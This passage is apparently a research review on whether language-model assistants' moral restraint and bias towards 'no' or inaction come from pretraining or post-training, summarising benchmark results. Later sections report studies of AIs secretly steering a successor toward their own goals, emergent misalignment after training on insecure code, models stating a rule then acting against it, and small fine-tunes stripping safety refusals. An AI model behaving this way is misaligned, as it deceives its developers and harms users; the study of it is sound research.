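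Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first, on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the options for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed, so its "no" was poor evidence of disapproval. When the model reasoned first, its score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

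The same models gave much steadier answers in other formats. Huang had them rate how acceptable each option was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording, and separately had them state a decision in their own words. Two other models classified the written decisions, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. In the typical configuration, the decisions correlated with the ratings at 0.87. So these assistants have fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, which a yes-or-no question can hide.

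The bias was largest when a model rated the two options about equally and disappeared when it clearly preferred one. The same model will therefore look much more consistent across wordings on questions with obvious answers than on hard ones, so the measured size of the bias depends on which dilemmas a researcher chooses.

Some newer models have the opposite tendency. In yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly balanced without reasoning, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, at +0.42. A reluctance to say "yes" may cancel this tendency in the ordinary format, or the neutral labels may bring out a tendency that the words "yes" and "no" don't. In either case, the preference for "no" is not a fixed property of assistants. Huang found no consistent pattern by size or release date, and none of the 23 configurations was a base model.

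A similar claim about questions outside ethics is poorly supported. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five assistants and concluded that they favour "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. Some questions asked whether the model agreed that a sentence was a definition, and others whether it disagreed. A consistent model would give opposite answers to each pair, so half its answers would be "no". In the published counts, "no" makes up 35 to 40% of the answers from four assistants and 51% of GPT-4o's. If anything, the four leaned towards "yes", or misread "disagree".

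Braun reached the other conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" questions with choices of the second option in a neutral version. But answering "no, I don't disagree" means choosing the first option, so the comparison should have used the first option's count. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but said "no" to the "disagree" questions only 1,390 times.

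### The injured deer and its mirror image

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of the preference for inaction. They had a language model rewrite ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' collection, each into two versions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, your friend will kill the deer only if you say so, and in the second, your friend will kill it unless you step in.

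Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. They treat one "yes" and one "no" as consistent, because the model then favours the same outcome each time. They call the measure framing-invariant because it detects a preference for acting or not acting that stays the same when the outcomes are swapped.

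The researchers kept 218 scenarios in which a language model reached opposite conclusions when it took on different philosophical roles, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. This selection raised the eight tested assistants' average omission bias rate to about 30%, compared with 17% on random samples from the full pool. The table gives the results for the chosen scenarios, in percent.

| Assistant | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
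|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

A model that chose "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would say "no" to both versions 25% of the time, so a rate of 27% is weak evidence of a preference by itself. Seven of the eight assistants said "no" to both more often than "yes" to both, which is better evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both more often than "no" to both, so its low omission rate doesn't mean that it ignored the framing.

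The test, which corresponds to the first and third roommate questions, can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", because "no" always means inaction. A model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission bias rate of 100%. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would separate the two preferences.

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts intended to reduce the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering reduced it on average, as did asking the model to state the relevant moral principle in a sentence and then apply it. Both prompts raised the share of consistent answers, but they also made "yes" to both versions more common. The other two prompts made the bias worse. One had the model give a tentative answer and argue against it, and the other had it imagine the reversed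 situation before answering.

The researchers suggest that a model that leans towards inaction early uses its later reasoning to justify that choice. This fits the result from the prompt that asked for a tentative answer. It explains less well why asking the model to imagine the reversed situation failed, since that prompt didn't require an early answer.

These results are also a reason to be cautious about generalising from the comparison of Llama 3.1 with its base model. Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter assistants differed more than fourfold in how often they said "no" to both versions, so a finding about one size may not hold for another. Gemini leans towards acting, which makes it even riskier to generalise from Llama to other families. Lee and colleagues did not test how the bias develops during training, so their benchmark can't make up for the lack of other pairs of base model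 and assistant.

### Rejecting harm while endorsing sacrifice

If assistants just had a habit of disagreeing, they should reject all sorts of moral claims. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* by giving 15 assistants the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Statements about instrumental harm propose harming some people to benefit a larger number, for example that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more lives overall. Statements about impartial beneficence propose helping others regardless of who they are, even if it requires personal sacrifice, for example that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could do a lot of good.

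People's average endorsement was 3.31 for instrumental harm and 3.65 for impartial beneficence. Eleven assistants gave stable enough answers on instrumental harm for the researchers to report an average, and nine of them rejected it more strongly than people did, including GPT-4 (2.04) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.53). On impartial beneficence, ten of the 14 assistants with stable answers endorsed it more strongly than people did. A small Gemma model had the highest average, 6.14, while larger models tended to be closer to people.

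Five assistants rejected instrumental harm more strongly than people did and also endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly. A general habit of disagreeing can't explain that combination, but it could explain the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which endorsed both less than people did. The team also averaged the answers across six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, which gives some further protection against surface habits.

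The questionnaire contains only nine statements, so Marraffini and colleagues added 90 new ones reviewed by experts in utilitarianism. Nine models gave similar averages on the new set. The human figures come from 282 mostly college-educated people, but a survey of 15,420 people in Latin America produced similar ones. All 15 models were instruction-tuned or chat models, so the results don't show where their rejection of instrumental harm came from.

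### Restraint, habit or caution

Some refusals depend on the proposed act. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that Himmelreich repeated, GPT-4o answered "no" 89% of the time in the footbridge dilemma but only 30.7% of the time in the trolley problem. "Yes" meant acting and "no" meant doing nothing in both dilemmas, so neither a bias toward inaction nor a bias toward "no" can explain the difference on its own. The model must have responded to something about pushing the man, even if it had only learned how people usually answer these two famous puzzles.

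But a side constraint should hold however the question is worded. An assistant that opposes an act when asked whether it approves, but endorses the same act when asked whether it opposes it, has not applied a constraint. Given Huang's finding about close cases, both accounts could be right about the same model. It may have a stable objection to pushing people off bridges and still decide closer dilemmas by a habitual response to the wording. Tests made up mostly of ambiguous dilemmas will then measure the habit much more than the objection.

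There is also a good case for inaction when an adviser lacks the facts. A user who asks whether to report her boss has usually given a short account from her side only. She can often report him later if she waits, but she may be unable to undo a report made on bad advice. The existing state of affairs can also be evidence of what should be done. Lee and colleagues worry about a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation for a patient without an appointment. The medical facts are identical in their example, but in ordinary life an operation is usually scheduled because a doctor recommended it.

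Many philosophers also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with this view could consistently decline both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some cognitive biases serve people well, and that deciding which ones a model should have is an ethical choice.

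But caution doesn't always favour inaction. The deer's death can't be undone, so a cautious adviser who was unsure about it would stop the friend in the second version. An assistant that says "no" to both versions lets the deer die. Caution also can't justify giving a different verdict just because the question says "oppose" instead of "approve".

A cautious person who lacked the facts would probably say so, but a forced choice between "yes" and "no" doesn't allow that answer. When GPT-4o could avoid a verdict on the trolley problem, it did so in 26.1% of its answers, which Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl note may be a reasonable response to a hard question. If caution causes the preference for inaction, the preference should weaken when the user supplies the missing facts and grow when the action is hard to reverse. Those details should matter much less if the preference is a habit.

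## Testing whether restraint was inherited or added

Researchers can use four methods to test whether an assistant inherited its disapproval of taking money from a neighbour's purse from its base model or acquired it in post-training. They can look for the same disapproval in the base model, give different base models the same fine-tuning data, change the pretraining text, or train the finished assistant further and see which of its answers change.

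### Looking for restraint in the base model

Even if a base model's completions already condemn the theft, the assistant's answer may not depend on that earlier disapproval, because post-training may have taught the same answer again. A developer who trained on thousands of example responses condemning stealing would probably get a disapproving assistant from almost any base model.

If the base model's answer doesn't condemn the theft, the evidence is weaker, because a base model may have learned more about right and wrong than its direct answers show. This was true of the small Llama model that Alizadeh and colleagues studied.

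The result also depends on who seems to be speaking. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Before any post-training, they told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action, which works against the developers or the public, in 45% of the scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts.

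The first model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. A second model, pretrained on the same text plus extra documents about well-behaved AIs, chose it only 9% of the time, which shows that a network of this size can tell the options apart. The first model's rate may reflect what people write about AI, which includes many villainous AIs, rather than a failure to understand the options. When the team removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining text, the rate fell to 31%.

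Human text contains people's expectations of machines as well as their views of one another, and a base model can learn both. It could therefore condemn theft when it continues an advice column and endorse deception when it continues text attributed to an AI. To learn what an assistant could have inherited, researchers should test the base model on text attributed to several speakers, including a human adviser, a criminal and an AI.

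### Giving different base models the same data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, applied the second method to cognitive biases. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and the instruction datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu 2 and Flan respectively. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu 2. Then they fine-tuned some copies of each base model on Tulu 2 and others on Flan.

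They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 fine-tuned models. A seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds. Without the repeats, a difference due to chance could look like an effect of the data.

The researchers measured 32 biases in each model. For each one, they gave the model a neutral prompt and a second prompt designed to trigger the bias, then compared the answers. To test anchoring, for example, they asked how much of something the model would allocate to a purpose. In the second prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction the bias predicts.

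A model's 32 scores make up its bias vector, and the more similar two models' biases are, the smaller the distance between their vectors. Models from the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models from different bases. Models trained on the same instruction data were 1.24 apart on average, compared with 1.28 for models trained on different instruction data. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups by their answers to individual scenarios, without information about their training, almost reproduced the division by base model.

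Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model made more difference than the instruction data, but neither effect was large. Models from different bases were about 12% further apart than models from the same base, while for instruction data the difference was about 4%. The biases also varied between random seeds. Even after averaging over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

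In this comparison, "pretraining" also includes architecture and size, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from. But the researchers found the same grouping in assistants that others had trained from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two models that are much more alike.

The stance experiments by Bhatia and colleagues had a similar design but a different result: the direction of change depended on the data, whichever base model they used. The two findings are compatible. Instruction data include some replies on contested topics but few that show how to treat an irrelevant number, and the base model probably has more influence where the fine-tuning data contain few relevant examples. Condemning theft is probably like a stance in this respect, because safety data include many requests for help with crime. A general reluctance to act across unrelated dilemmas seems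 more like a cognitive bias.

Swapping datasets can't detect a moral judgment that all the base models share. If every base model has learned from human text that robbing the elderly is wrong, every assistant trained from them may condemn it, whichever dataset the researcher uses. The choice of base model would then seem to make no difference, even though the disapproval came from the base models.

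### Biases that appear only after fine-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with the Llama 3.1 comparison, in which the chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases but the base model did not. But some of their own base models' biases also became visible only after fine-tuning. The table gives scores for the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure gain) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

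| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six base scores differed significantly from zero, but all six scores did after fine-tuning. In the first two rows, most OLMo models with swapped data still had negative scores, and most T5 models still had positive ones. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias in the base model, which fine-tuning brings out.

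If they are right, chat training could have exposed an omission bias that Llama acquired in pretraining. Comparing a base model with its assistant, as one study did, shows which stage made a bias appear, while the other study's comparison of assistants from different bases shows why the bias differs between models.

The latent bias is still a hypothesis. Base models may score near zero because they can't follow the question, and two networks may respond differently to the same training for reasons unrelated to biases in their pretraining text. The studies also cover different biases. The 32 biases include status quo bias, which is closely related to omission bias, but the main result is about all 32 together, so any single bias could still depend mostly on the instruction data. Flan and Tulu 2 are sets of demonstrations, whereas Meta's chat models also go through preference optimization.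 A researcher could test the hypothesis for omission bias by giving Llama 3.1 and another base model the same chat training, with and without a preference stage, and measuring the bias after each stage.

### Changing the pretraining text

Researchers can show that pretraining text caused a difference between two assistants by changing that text and keeping all later training the same. In an early experiment, described in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored the pretraining text with a reward model and trained the network to predict text given its score. This reduced undesirable output, such as offensive comments, up to tenfold. It also satisfied human preferences much better than the usual pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

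Tice and colleagues varied only what the pretraining text contained about AI. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. In two of the four versions, synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly or well made up about 1% of the training text. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each base model chose the misaligned action.

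| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

For each scenario from the articles, the team had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. A model might therefore do well on those scenarios by copying what the AIs in the documents did. But the misaligned share fell almost as far on the textbook scenarios, for which the team wrote no documents.

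The effect also persisted after all four models went through the same post-training (SFT and DPO). When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one whose training data included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. Comparing two base models may therefore not even show which will become the more restrained assistant.

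Each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the runs with other random seeds. A more basic limitation is that the added documents were deliberately one-sided and closely related to the test. The results show that pretraining text can give a model lasting restraint, but ordinary human text contains far fewer than 2,800 good examples for every temptation.

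### Early and late additions

The studies differ on whether such text has to be present from the start. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, the misaligned share was 15.2% for that model and 13.2% for the one trained with the documents throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that late additions did not improve choices in moral dilemmas.

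Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Another model wrote the comments, which assessed the document so far against a written set of principles. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end, and all went through the same supervised fine-tuning. The team then tested the models on dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting the fraud and hiding it so that patients can keep the drug.

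The 3-billion-parameter models with early comments chose the misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than those with late comments. Early comments also shifted the models' top values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice. In smaller models with less pretraining, the difference in misaligned choices was only about 4 points.

The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs in situations broadly similar to those in the test. Minder and colleagues' comments concerned ordinary web pages, so their models had to apply the principles to situations much less like the training examples. Late training may be enough for the easier task, where the test resembles the training documents.

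Minder and colleagues also found a way to trace an assistant's behavior to its pretraining. They removed from the SFT data every example that cited a particular article of the principles. The assistant with early comments still cited that article, on average 21% as often as after the full SFT, while an assistant without any comments never did. These citations must have come from pretraining, because the later data contained none. A similar experiment could remove every mention of one kind of wrongdoing from the post-training data to test whether moral restraint also comes from pretraining.

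But early comments gave an advantage in the dilemmas only when SFT used replies in the style of the comments rather than the source datasets' original replies. A base model can therefore contain a value that its assistant doesn't express, and a researcher who tested only the assistant would miss it.

### Text by assistants in the pretraining data

Other language models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote Tice and colleagues' documents, and a Qwen model wrote Minder and colleagues' comments. Any restraint that models learned from these additions during pretraining therefore came from text written by assistants rather than people, even though they learned it before post-training.

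The same problem affects ordinary base models. Minder and colleagues note that AI companies already generate synthetic data on the scale of pretraining, citing reports from NVIDIA and the developers of the Chinese Kimi models. Even the plainest of Tice and colleagues' models, whose data are public, had a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and answers in midtraining. These made up 2% of that stage, and the team included them to familiarize the models with the test format.

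Some developers go further and teach a model how its assistant should behave before post-training begins, by continuing pretraining on documents about the desired rules or character. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique and cites Anthropic research in which documents about a constitution improved a model's later behaviour, and OpenAI research in which such effects tended to disappear after training for reasoning. A model saved just after training on such documents would still be a base model in the usual sense, since it has had no SFT or preference training, but it would already have learned some of its developer's rules.

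A 2026 base model that disapproves of the theft may be imitating people on advice forums, chatbot replies that someone posted online, or documents that a developer wrote to encourage such judgments. Chatbot replies in the pretraining data can pass on the effects of another company's preference training, just as they can in SFT data. This weakens any test that treats the base model as a record of human opinion.

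Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using base models trained on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but those models are much less capable. They can also filter the data. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to find discussion of AI and hostile machines, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining text. Such a list would miss relationship advice that a chatbot wrote without mentioning AI, the kind of text that matters most for the purse question.

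### Training the assistant further

If post-training changes a base model only superficially, a little more training should undo the change. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises evidence for this view. Ten hostile training examples can be enough to make an assistant comply with harmful requests, and safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Theoretical work also predicts that fine-tuning makes assistants drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. It does not necessarily follow that restraint was added if further training easily removes it, or inherited if it lasts.

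Minder and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. They trained their assistants on 60,000 more examples from an educational chemistry collection. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%, depending on the model. Choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the models with early comments still did better than the others. When 3,000 of the original safety examples were mixed into the chemistry data, compliance was again about 2%. Refusals were therefore easily lost but also easy to preserve, while some of the values from early pretraining lasted even without the safety examples.

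How easily a model loses a behaviour does not reliably show where the behaviour came from. The models with early comments had seen harmful documents criticised throughout pretraining, but their refusals were not clearly more durable than those of the other models.

Baines and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In midtraining, some models learned about AIs that follow a charter, which favours the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year and ignores price. Others learned about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. After instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. They then tested the models on cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew. The largest model followed the charter in 90% of these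 cases if it had learned about AIs that follow the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% if it had learned about AIs that do that.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The charter model now followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the other model chose the cheapest crew in 46%. Both had learned their rule before any SFT, from training on 190 million tokens of documents and ordinary text. Someone who saw only how quickly the rule disappeared might well have concluded that post-training had added it.

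The conflicting examples also changed how the charter model responded to cost. After the original fine-tuning, it chose the charter's crew about as often when that crew was much more expensive as when it was slightly more expensive. After the 164 replacements, it chose that crew less often as the price rose. The charter had functioned somewhat like a side constraint, but now seemed to be traded off against money, at least in the one artificial task tested.

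### Fine-tuning on bad examples

Training an assistant on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful on unrelated subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Two studies from 2026 gave such assistants questionnaires on moral foundations. In both, "base" means the assistant before it was trained on the bad examples, so neither compares the results with those of a model that has had only pretraining.

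In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. The table averages the results over the three sizes. The first two measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. The third runs from −0.5 (the original assistant's moral leaning) to 0.5 (the opposite leaning).

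| Measure | Original | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Moral foundations | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

The wrong trivia answers made the models more harmful and reversed their moral leaning. Insecure code also made them more harmful, but it moved their questionnaire answers further in the original direction. Vaugrante and colleagues call the code results inconsistent and say that some questionnaire items are ambiguous.

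Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar mismatch after training four assistants on insecure code. They had GPT-4o rate the assistants' answers to open questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100, and GPT-4.1's average fell from 93 to 42. On the moral questionnaire, most of the four still rated care and fairness highly, and their ratings of the other foundations rose. The rise may reflect a tendency to choose high numbers more than stronger moral views.

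Costa and Vicente checked whether the assistants trained on insecure code had adopted the character of a villain. They told three of the original assistants to play eight unpleasant people, including a vengeful prison guard, and the ratings for care and fairness dropped. The ratings of the assistants trained on insecure code had not dropped in this way. They also had the assistants answer as 100 varied characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, and its repeated answers as the same character became less consistent. Costa and Vicente argue that the training damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters.

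Further training may damage abilities that the assistant and its base model both need, rather than making the assistant behave like its base model again. Harmless training had some of the same effects, since GPT-4o also gave 48% of its ratings at the ends of the scale after training on secure code. To show that an assistant was returning to its base model, a researcher would have to give the base model the same questionnaire and check that the assistant's answers were moving towards the base model's.

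### Verdicts and conduct

An assistant that rates care highly and then writes harmful advice shows restraint in its verdicts but not in its behaviour. Baines and colleagues found the same gap between what their charter models said and what they did. The model that followed the charter in 90% of conflicts and the one that followed it in 13% were about equally good at saying in conversation what the charter said, and about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model that reasoned before answering often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it verbatim, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

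Vaugrante and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Across 15 original, misaligned and retrained models, those that stated more harmful intentions usually also gave more harmful answers (rank correlation 0.90). The match was much looser for models retrained on correct trivia. Their stated intentions were nearly harmless again, scoring 0.09 for harmfulness, but their answers still scored 0.43. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt.

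A model's statements may therefore help identify badly misaligned models but fail to distinguish between two models that both express good values. General approval of care rules out few actions, whereas a judgment about a particular act is closer to the model's actual choice. Even a specific judgment doesn't guarantee matching behavior, since about one time in five Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo assistant took the action it had judged wrong.

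These results concern assistants, and verdicts could relate to conduct differently in base models. Tice and colleagues came closest to comparing conduct within a model pair by giving the same scenarios to each base model and to the assistant they made from it. But the models only chose between two descriptions of actions. Tice and colleagues say that their scores reflect "propensities rather than execution", and that their models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks.

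Baines and colleagues' crew assignments could provide a fairer test of a base model and its assistant, because a base model can fill in the next line of a dispatcher's log without knowing how to chat. A researcher could ask both models which crew the rules favour, then have them complete the log as the downsides of following the rules grow. Since a base model tends to continue a text in character, the researcher should use logs by both honest and corrupt dispatchers, to see whether the assistant stays honest where its base model does not.
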